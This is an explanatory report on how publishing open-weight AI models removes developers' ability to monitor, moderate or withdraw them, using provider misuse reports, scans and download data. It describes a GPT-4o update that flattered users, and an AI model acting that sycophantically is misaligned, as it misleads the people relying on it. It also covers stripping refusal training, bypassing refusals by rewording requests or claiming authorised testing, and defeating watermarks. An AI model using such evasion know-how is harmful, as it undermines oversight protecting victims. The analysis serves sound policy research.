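# Open-weight release and the loss of developers' ability to observe misuse

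## What developers can no longer see or stop after release

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model (called inference) without further help from its developer. The weights are an ordinary file. For gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI published in August 2025, they take up about 65 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

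The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people use the model through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose developers publish the weights, data and code without restriction. Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source", though most of their developers keep the training code and data private. Much of the dispute over publishing weights is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what closed models, earlier open models and other technology already pose.

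One standard argument for caution starts from what the developer can see and do once the file is out.

### One harmful request, two routes

If someone asks a closed model to write a program that copies saved passwords off other people's computers, the developer can connect the request with whatever they ask later through the same account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how one company handles such requests. Smaller models called classifiers check the conversation for particular kinds of violation while it runs. If a classifier flags an attempt to write malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt that steer the answer away from harm, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. Human reviewers can also look into a pattern of violations, warn the user or close the account. Because a careful user might split the job into innocent-looking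 pieces, Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for trouble that shows up only in aggregate.

Now the same person downloads gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. It needs 16 gigabytes of memory (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025), which many laptops have. The model runs on the user's own computer and requires no OpenAI account, so OpenAI's reviewers have no prompts to review and no account to close. No classifier checks the exchange unless the user installs one, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can trivially disable such a filter.

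A downloaded model keeps one of the developer's safeguards, its training to refuse harmful requests, but the user can remove that too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Anyone who does this can publish the altered copy, known as a derivative, so that others get a compliant model without having to remove the training themselves. Other people's defences, such as antivirus software on the victims' machines, remain in place, but the developer has no part in them.

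### The argument and its premises

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, put "loss of visibility for developers" at the head of their list of misuse risks. Their co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, so the point has support from at least one firm with an interest in open release. Developers in this position, they write, cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse back to its source. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

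1. Some people will try to use a capable model to do harm.
2. A developer that controls access to the model can notice some of these attempts, and can respond by blocking requests, banning accounts or withdrawing the model.
3. Those responses prevent some harm, because at least some of the people who meet them give up or make do with a worse tool.
4. A developer that publishes the weights loses these responses for copies that other people run, and cannot recover them by reversing the release.
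5. So publishing the weights of a capable model permits some harm that a closed release would have prevented.

The argument concludes that release has a drawback but does not estimate its size. Someone can accept every step and still favour release because they think the benefits are larger.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for the loss of control. It names five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones: broader access, greater customizability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the "inability to rescind model access", and the "inability to monitor or moderate model usage". Researchers still use this list, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats it in full. Customizability lets a user train away the model's refusals, and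 it matters more when nobody is monitoring the result.

Monitoring and moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues treat as a single property, are worth separating because a developer can monitor without moderating. Monitoring means observing prompts, outputs and account behaviour. A developer that could observe misuse but not moderate it would still learn which kinds occur, and could warn the police or a likely victim. Moderation means acting on what the developer observes, for instance by refusing one request or banning one account without affecting other users. Moderation therefore depends on monitoring, but rescission, the withdrawal of a model already released, does not, because a company can switch a model off for all its users without reading any prompts.

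After publishing a model's weights, the developer may recover some ability to monitor and moderate its use if the companies that run the model for customers agree to help. But the developer permanently loses the ability to rescind access to any copy on someone else's disk.

### Where the copy runs

How much oversight the developer loses depends on whose machines run the model, and Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three settings. A user may run the model locally, on a personal computer or a privately owned cluster; install it on general-purpose machines rented from a cloud service such as Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure; or buy access from a dedicated inference host, such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, which runs the model on its own machines.

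In all of these settings, Kapoor and colleagues write, developers "do not observe inference by default". A developer may still be able to arrange some monitoring or moderation with a dedicated host, which knows which models its customers are using. A general cloud company has a customer account on file but need not know which model, if any, is running on the machines it rents out. The argument that developers lose the ability to observe misuse is strongest for local use, where there is no company in between to ask for help. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, call locally hosted models "less monitorable or not monitorable".

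Running the largest models locally is expensive, however. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even in a compressed form, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each. The recommended set-up for DeepSeek v3 cost $256,000, not including servers. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is a risk mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. That conclusion is reasonable for the largest models, but smaller ones need less hardware. One 80-gigabyte processor is enough for gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek has released small models, trained to imitate its R1, that run on a personal computer.

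Even if nearly all use of a model went through cooperative hosts, the remainder could include a large share of the misuse, so where most people run these models is a poor measure of the loss. Ordinary users may well prefer a host because they then don't need their own hardware. Someone planning a crime has a reason to avoid hosts, and can do so by choosing a smaller model that runs on the hardware they have.

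### Taking a model back

In April 2025, OpenAI rescinded an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The updated model, fully rolled out by Friday 25 April, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode shows how quickly a company can replace a closed model for everyone who uses it. It is not evidence of how well monitoring catches criminals, because the fault was OpenAI's own and nobody had misused the model.

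Casper and colleagues compare this rollback with the case of gpt-oss-120b, which by their count people download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If OpenAI had found a comparable fault in that model, it could have published a corrected version, asked users to switch, and asked Hugging Face to take the old one down. Bengio and colleagues think such removal is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. When OpenAI released the model, it warned in the model card that attackers could retrain the weights for harm, leaving the company no chance "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

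Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, which had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order forced it to disable both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic could therefore withdraw access even though it could not tell its users apart well enough to moderate them. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned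 the next day. The developer of an open-weight model could not have taken any of these steps for copies already in circulation.

It is much less clear whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic disputed the need for it and reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from the same line as the earlier, open-weight Kimi K2. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to another model for this task and lost very little. Legitimate customers went without Fable 5 for more than two weeks, an interruption that a company running its own copy of an open-weight model does not face.

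### Privacy as an objection

Developers have no good reason to observe much of the use that open-weight release hides from them. Kapoor and colleagues mention health care and finance, where the content is sensitive or regulation limits where an organisation may send its data. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers can use it to summarise patient records without sending them to an AI company. The early partners that tested gpt-oss for OpenAI included the telecoms company Orange, and some of these partners hosted the models on their own premises for data security. Individuals may also not want a company to keep their questions about an illness or a debt. On this view, the loss of visibility described in the cautious argument is one of the main reasons to publish weights.

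The privacy objection to monitoring is serious, and closed providers' own practices support it. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data to detect and study attempts to get around Fable 5's safeguards, a change it says "carries real costs for us with customers". Solaiman and colleagues also list surveillance among the concerns about API monitoring. Providers can reduce the problem. For some of its analysis, Anthropic groups conversations into broad topics to protect privacy. But a developer cannot know in advance which users are trying to steal passwords, so catching them means processing other users' prompts too.

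The objection shows that monitoring has a drawback, but it does not make any of the premises above false. Nor does it show that the misuse is harmless or that monitoring would have missed it. The hospital and the password thief both benefit because nothing they type reaches the developer, and the hospital's good reasons for wanting this do not protect the thief's victims. Privacy is a benefit to weigh against whatever harm the developer could have prevented, and it counts most where the data are sensitive and the model is too weak to be of much use to a criminal.

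### How much would monitoring have stopped?

The remaining premise, that a developer's responses prevent harm, is the only one that cannot be settled by looking at how release works. OpenAI clearly cannot read prompts on a stranger's laptop. To determine how much harm this allows, one would need to know how many harmful requests a closed provider notices, how often it acts before the user gets what they came for, and how many of the people it stops then do the same harm by other means.

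Kapoor and colleagues raised doubts about the first of these in 2024. They wrote that a closed model is easier to monitor, but that it is unclear whether the provider would reliably identify misuse. They gave the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in software. A defender trying to repair a program and an attacker trying to break into it may type the same words. A provider that can't tell them apart must either block useful work or allow the attack. Anthropic had this problem with Fable 5, where the improved classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

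Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but this total does not show how many of the banned users intended harm, because Anthropic can ban an account for breaking any of its terms, including the rule on which countries it serves. The total also does not show what those users did after losing their accounts.

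## What closed providers' misuse reports show about monitoring

Anthropic and OpenAI report how many accounts they ban, and they also describe individual cases of misuse, including what the user asked for, how the model responded and sometimes what happened after the company intervened. Each company chooses which cases to publish and has a commercial interest in looking vigilant. Even so, the reports include many failures, and they are the most direct evidence available on whether a developer's responses prevent harm.

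### 832 accounts banned for cyberattacks

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The sample is not random, because the researchers selected it from a larger number of banned accounts, taking those with enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. A user stopped by a classifier at the first request would leave little to match, so the sample probably leans towards people who made some progress before they were banned.

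Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack. Of the 832, 560 (67.3%) used AI to develop malware, or 574 if other kinds of attack tools are included. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between computers inside a network already broken into. A ban is less useful against preparation because a person who already has a working program keeps it. Cisco Talos, a security research group that studies logs attackers leave exposed, describes a model that began resisting a user's requests for a tool to knock websites offline only after it had delivered a basic version.

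Guru and colleagues also scored each account out of 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the model's capacity to enable the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers think AI is helping attackers do more, but say better detection may explain part of the rise. The figures fit either explanation, since a company that gets better at spotting serious attackers will ban more of them even if their number stays the same.

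### How long operations ran

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (covertly using Claude's answers to train another company's model). Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

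When Anthropic explains how it found a case, it usually credits its own detection or investigations. In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a virus. Anthropic's investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from places where the company does not offer it. Other leads came from outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, told Anthropic about a user producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led to an account that was mass-producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

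The company rarely says how long an operation ran before it intervened, but the durations it does give are long. An activist hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month, using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacker rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used another stolen key for about three weeks. A network of roughly 70 fake news sites was publishing by September 2025 and must have run for most of three months, since the disruptions in the report date from December or later.

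Attacks can be much faster. In one ShinyHunters breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft of a company's data in only hours. Banning such attackers after three weeks may protect later victims, but the first ones will already have lost their data.

Some bans also left the harmful project running. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to write software for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the engineering. The ban did not affect the system, because it runs on the intelligence service's premises with a local model.

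Blocking requests as they arrive seems to have been more effective in one biology case. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain, but it could also help someone make one. Because Anthropic's classifiers block these requests on stronger models, all the exchanges took place on two of the company's weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mainly clerical help. This fits the premise that some people who meet a safeguard settle for a worse tool, although the judgement of how much the models helped is the company's own.

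The platform for life scientists is a less encouraging example. Its developer built in a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

### A refused plan that went ahead

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case that both sides of the argument can use. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user wanted to spread negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings, and send politicians complaints from invented foreign residents. The user also planned to stir up anger over living costs, turn attention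 to American tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped asking.

At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The report broadly followed the refused plan, except for the part about Inner Mongolia, and listed hashtags that the operators said they had launched. OpenAI's investigators found one of the hashtags on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models, which did not appear to have generated the memes.

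Other reports that the user wanted edited described a far larger effort called "cyber special operations". It employed at least hundreds of people and ran thousands of fake accounts. Its tactics included filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended and, on one occasion, posing as US immigration officials to intimidate a critic. The teams reportedly relied on locally run AI models, mostly Chinese open-weight ones. One monthly report named DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used these models, but it matched several of the user's other claims to activity visible online, including a website that published dissidents' personal details.

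OpenAI could expose the network because it could read what the user typed. If the teams did run DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, the developers of those models could not read their prompts. But OpenAI saw as much as it did only because the user was careless. If the user had edited the reports with a local model, OpenAI would have seen little more than a plan that ChatGPT had refused to help with. The refusal may have slowed the operators or lowered the quality of their work, but it did not stop them.

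The campaign against Takaichi achieved little, for reasons that had little to do with OpenAI. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most-viewed meme that investigators found on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, which they could do regardless of which model had written the posts. So when a harm has to pass through a public platform, someone else can still notice misuse that the model's developer can't see.

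Some operators with access to local models still use closed ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two more groups of accounts, likely from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI banned them and could not say why they had chosen an American model. Hackers seem to do the same. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that those in the Cisco Talos study used mostly closed models. This is partly because the logs came from machines running tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, but closed providers clearly still have plenty of misuse to catch.

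### What the records leave out

These reports cover only misuse that somebody detected. Neither company knows the total amount of misuse of its models, so nobody can calculate what share it catches. For example, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period its report covers. Either strong safeguards or undetected attackers could explain that result.

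The harm a ban prevented is even harder to measure. OpenAI banned a group, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run a romance scam on Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these claims, and to estimate how much money the ban saved, it would have needed to know much more, such as whether the scammers quickly switched to another model.

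OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far a campaign spreads. Many of the published cases score low, and Anthropic says that in several it acted before the operation could build an audience. That may be right, but such campaigns often fail even when no AI company intervenes. In a case linked to the Russian network Rybar, OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single prompt. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. The main difference seemed to be how many followers each account had. An operation with few followers would probably have reached few people even if OpenAI had not banned the people running it.

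### When an attack looks like a security test

People outside the AI companies occasionally get to read what someone misusing a model typed. In 2026 the security researchers OALABS obtained more than 1,000 sessions in which one hacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, tools that let a model write and run programs. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the hacker had copied the tools onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the hacker's files and shared them with OALABS. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies but did not confirm that the hacker had made any money.

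The hacker had little skill and often gave vague instructions, leaving Claude to find weaknesses and write the code to exploit them. Across all the sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. The hacker got past most of them by rewording the request. Anthropic or OpenAI may have noticed something, but neither acted in time to protect the 14 companies.

The hacker usually claimed to be doing authorised security testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Thousands of legitimate testers describe their work to AI models in the same terms. The case supports Kapoor and colleagues' doubt that closed providers would reliably identify misuse. Cisco Talos found much the same in its logs, where claiming to own the target was often enough. The OALABS researchers oppose broader refusals, which they think would hurt defenders more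 than attackers, who can turn to older or less restrictive models. In one of the Talos cases, an attacker switched to such a model, which completed the task.

The objection is strongest when a provider judges one request at a time, but a whole history can reveal much more. Most of the policy violations came when the hacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which Help Net Security notes is unlikely to be part of a legitimate test. The hacker also asked Claude to edit a CV that gave their full name, location and education. Anyone who read these sessions together would have had little doubt about what was happening. But the provider would first have had to find them among other users' sessions, and the Claude installation had previously belonged to a software developer, whose ordinary work was in the same files.

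Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or weapons. Its classifier let most of this through by design, and the company writes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical areas. It concludes that developers can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through "trusted user programs", which check who the users are. A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up this control over who uses it.

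### What imperfect monitoring still yields

Monitoring can be useful even if it misses many attackers. Bans interrupt the people they catch, and some may not return. Anthropic also contacted authorities, other companies and the victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates to help deal with the damage. The affiliates had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Contacting the victims could help them shut the intruders out and warn their own customers, though it could not undo the theft.

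Investigating one case can also help a company stop later ones. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used their findings to update its classifiers, and that its most capable models now block requests such as those for ransomware as they arrive. Anthropic also improved its safeguards against weapons work after investigating cases of it. These changes could prevent more harm than the original bans because they apply to every later user of the service. It is unknown how much harm they prevent, and the safeguards still have gaps. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions.

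An open-weight developer can read these reports too, but it can apply their lessons only to its next model.

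## What can be observed of open-weight models in use

A developer that publishes weights gets no logs from the copies other people run. Outsiders can still learn something about those copies by scanning the internet for machines running them, counting downloads, and examining harmful material or crimes that come to light later.

### Scanning for exposed machines

Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that loads a model and lets other software send it requests. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to anyone on the internet, and many users have done so, intentionally or not.

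SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, spent 293 days looking for these exposed machines with Censys, a company that maps the internet by scanning it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. That total counts every machine found during the search, including the 36% seen only once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Censys's *Ollama Drama* (2025) better shows how many are reachable at one time. On a single day in September 2025, Censys found 21,100, then discarded about half because they looked like decoys that security teams set up to attract hackers. Of the remaining 10,600, only 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. SentinelLABS does not mention removing decoys, so its total may include some.

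Neither team could read what users typed. The SentinelLABS and Censys researchers judged what the machines were for by looking at system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before anyone uses it. A Reuters account of the study, Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, says they could see these instructions for roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of that quarter could enable harm, including hacking, scams, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. That is just under 2% of all the models they observed, but the instructions for the other three-quarters are unknown. The original report gives a narrower figure of at least 201 machines with standard "uncensored" prompts, which instruct the model to ignore its safety limits.

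A system prompt is weak evidence for or against misuse. Someone testing a model's defences might use an uncensored prompt, and a scammer can get plenty of help from a model whose only instruction is to be a helpful assistant.

The scan's larger weakness is that it cannot reach private machines, so it provides far more information about people who leave their machines open than about people with something to hide. A computer with Ollama's default setting does not respond to outside requests, so the scan misses a criminal who installs the program and changes nothing. It also misses anyone who runs models with other software.

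Exposed machines could still be useful to criminals, because a stranger can send them requests without an account. SentinelLABS warns that an attacker could use them to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. The owner might notice this misuse, but the model's developer would not.

### Counting downloads

Download counts include some people whom scans miss, since even a model that runs privately usually has to be obtained from a public source. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) reports that people downloaded a set of 6,644 models from Hugging Face more than 22 million times in the 30 days to 4 July 2026. ThreatDown sells security monitoring to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the threat looking large, but it explains its method clearly enough for others to repeat it.

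ThreatDown searched Hugging Face for models whose names contained any of five words that signal the removal of refusals, such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". It found 15,865 uploads, or 6,644 after merging duplicates. It left out broader terms that would also have matched ordinary models and ones made for adult content. The publishers chose the labels, and ThreatDown did not test whether the models behaved as advertised.

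Not everyone who downloads a model advertised as having no refusals misuses it. Security testers want models that will discuss attacks, and novelists may want one that will write a violent scene. The number of downloads also differs from the number of users, because one person can download several models or the same one repeatedly, and a single download can supply any number of private copies, each usable for years. The 22 million figure shows that such models are popular and easy to get from a mainstream site, but it doesn't show what share of their users do harm.

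Download counts are more informative when a model has a narrower purpose. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined derivatives of image models made to depict real people. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, it found 34,439 derivatives tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. The paper also examined 2,083 deepfake models in detail, and 96% of them depicted women. It found no sign that the people depicted had consented. Not all of the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

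Uploads of new deepfake models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released its open-weight image model Flux. By December, 44% of uploads of the most common type of Flux derivative depicted identifiable people. Anyone could have learned this from public listings within months of the release, without seeing any prompts.

Hawkins and colleagues could not determine how many images people made with the models, or how many of those images were sexual. They did not generate any images themselves, for ethical reasons. Civitai bans sexual images of real people, so creators have a reason to hide what a model is for, although about 15% of the "Celebrity" models were also tagged "sexy". The study covers only public listings of open models, so it misses private sharing and does not compare open models with closed ones.

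### Harm that surfaces later

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, sees the material itself. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before.

These totals do not separate open from closed models. A file sometimes carries a record of the software that made it, but offenders can remove this. The charity does say that open-source tools "remain the tool of choice" for offenders, because they run locally and lack moderation. This judgement comes from its analysts' experience, which includes reading offenders' forums on the dark web. The analysts have seen offenders there warn each other not to use cloud-based models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, in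 case the company could identify them, and some forums ban members who try to use such models.

This is unusually direct evidence about why people choose a model they can run themselves. These offenders avoid services where they expect monitoring, which supports the claim that monitoring deters some offenders. The evidence also shows that offenders deterred from those services can do the same harm with another tool. It is limited because it comes from communities that care a great deal about anonymity, and other offenders may be less careful. The charity also describes AI companion sites, some advertised on mainstream social media, that can generate criminal images during a chat.

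The rise in videos is harder to interpret. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that new open-source video models may have contributed, but says that the foundation does not record whether they did. The foundation's totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Much of the material is on offline devices or passes through encrypted networks, where the foundation cannot see it.

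There are far fewer known cases involving terrorism, and the published data on them reveal even less about the type of model used. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, tracks cases in which AI served as an assistant in a real plot or attack. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, though the AI's help may not have been necessary for those deaths. The published totals do not separate open from closed models, so they cannot show whether the loss of monitoring contributed to any of the cases.

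### Tracing a model

An investigator who finds harmful material or an unfamiliar model may want to know which published model it came from. Developers can help by giving a model a watermark, a hidden property that identifies it. Casper and colleagues describe several methods, including adding a faint statistical pattern to whatever the model writes or draws. If the software that runs the model adds the pattern, a user with the weights can avoid it by using different software. A more durable method builds the watermark into the weights, for instance by training the model to respond unusually to particular inputs or by spreading a pattern of tiny changes across the weights.

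But users can change those weights. Further training (fine-tuning) overwrites some of them, and merging blends the weights of two models. Quantization, which rounds the weights so that the model needs less memory, can blur small differences between them. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which modifications like these made watermarks in a model's output undetectable. A stronger watermark may survive more changes but is easier to notice.

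Users can weaken a watermark without trying to hide anything, by quantizing a model (rounding its weights) to help it fit on ordinary hardware. Of the quantization formats that SentinelLABS observed on exposed machines, 72% were 4-bit, a heavy form of rounding.

Investigators can also compare the weights of two models. A lightly modified copy still resembles the original, and statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently. This works even if the developer never added a mark, but the investigator generally needs both sets of weights, and a criminal running a private copy will not supply them. Checking every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. These methods also work poorly on models merged from several parents and on models trained to imitate another model's answers, whose weights may look nothing like the original's.

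Even perfect tracing would identify only the model, not the person using it. If investigators could prove that a deepfake came from Flux, Black Forest Labs would have useful evidence that people misuse Flux but would not know who made the picture. Tse and colleagues think these methods can make anonymous misuse harder and help with attribution afterwards.

Few developers seem to use methods for establishing provenance, meaning where a model came from and how people have changed it, or at least few say they do. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of October 2025, among those that had released a language model that year, and chose each organisation's most downloaded family. They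 found no provenance method documented for any of the ten, or for any of the image and video models they also checked, chosen because people commonly use them for deepfakes. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may use a method without mentioning it. Secrecy would make sense for a watermark, since a known one is easier to remove.

### Signals from elsewhere

Developers can also look for indirect signs of misuse. The 2026 framework from Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise focused on AI safety, lists three ways to do this. Developers can study abuse of comparable closed models to infer what people may be doing with downloaded ones, examine derivatives that others post publicly, and share early warnings and responses to incidents with other organisations.

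The first of these assumes that people misuse open and closed models in similar ways. That may be reasonable for phishing emails or malware, where criminals use both, but it fits poorly with the offenders described by the Internet Watch Foundation, who avoid monitored services. A developer that looked only at records of closed-model use could badly underestimate that kind of abuse.

Watching public derivatives is more promising, as the Flux example shows, and a hosting site can remove a model that breaks its rules. Civitai has reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. But a site can't check models that people share privately. Shared warnings are useful only after someone has noticed a problem.

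Tse and colleagues accept that these signals do not restore the developer's ability to see how people use its model, but say the signals can reveal kinds of misuse.

### What hosts can see

Many people pay an inference host to run open-weight models for them. The host handles every prompt and can monitor its customers much as a closed provider does, which is the strongest reason to think that less has been lost. Most people have little choice but to use a host for the largest models. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which Hadley says is too many for anyone to run on hardware at home. The Censys snapshot is consistent with this, since about 87% of the models running on exposed machines took up less than 10 gigabytes and well under 1% took up more than 100.

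Sometimes the developer is also a host. Moonshot AI was already offering Kimi K3 as a service 11 days before it published the weights, and a company can still monitor customers who keep using its service after publication.

Some criminals rent models through services such as WormGPT and Xanthorox. ThreatDown found that these services mostly repackage existing models running on mainstream infrastructure, and that they relied on technology from companies including Google Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A host could detect and cut off such a service, but it might have trouble telling the criminals apart because their prompts could all arrive through the reseller's account.

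How much of this detection happens is unknown. Neither ThreatDown nor SentinelLABS measured what share of open-weight use goes through hosts, or how often hosts act against abuse. Hadley argues that hosts are well placed to check customers who run models without safeguards at scale, and wants them to be required to do so. For now, detection depends largely on the individual host. Hadley also calls a model's size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because someone with enough hardware could offer an altered frontier model from a country with permissive laws. Customers would then need only an account, and the host would have no interest in reporting them.

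Even a responsible host that bans a customer does not have to tell the model's developer, so the developer may learn nothing from the case. When Reuters asked Meta how people might report concerns about misuse of open models, a spokesperson declined to answer and pointed to the company's safety tools and guide for developers. Microsoft told Reuters that it monitors for emerging threats and patterns of misuse.

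Private deployments remain unobserved even when they run in a data centre. SentinelLABS found that 32% of the exposed machines it studied were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. Such a company can shut down a machine if somebody reports it, but it does not normally read the prompts its customers send to software they installed themselves. On home networks and small rented servers, often nobody can intervene. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method.

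Monitoring by hosts is therefore a good way to address harms that require a very large model, provided that hosts take it seriously. It does much less against abusive imagery. Hawkins and colleagues found that people can make deepfake models on consumer hardware, and the offenders in the Internet Watch Foundation's report choose local tools to avoid companies that might be watching.

### Why closed models dominate the record

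Most detailed accounts of AI misuse involve closed models, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI employ people to look for misuse, keep the prompts that reveal it and publish some of what they find. Nobody does this for a model on a private computer. Police who seize the computer may find the model and perhaps saved conversations, but they usually need some other reason to suspect the owner first. Chinese influence teams were reportedly running local models, which OpenAI learned only because one user asked ChatGPT to edit the teams' reports.

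The same bias could affect Tech Against Terrorism's tracker. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) describes its entries as "public cases", and a plot is more likely to become a public AI case if a company has kept the conversation. Even if plotters used open and closed models equally often, closed models would probably appear in the tracker more often. Hadley adds that arrests and prosecutions lag behind events by months or years, so the tracker may contain little evidence about the newest open-weight models.

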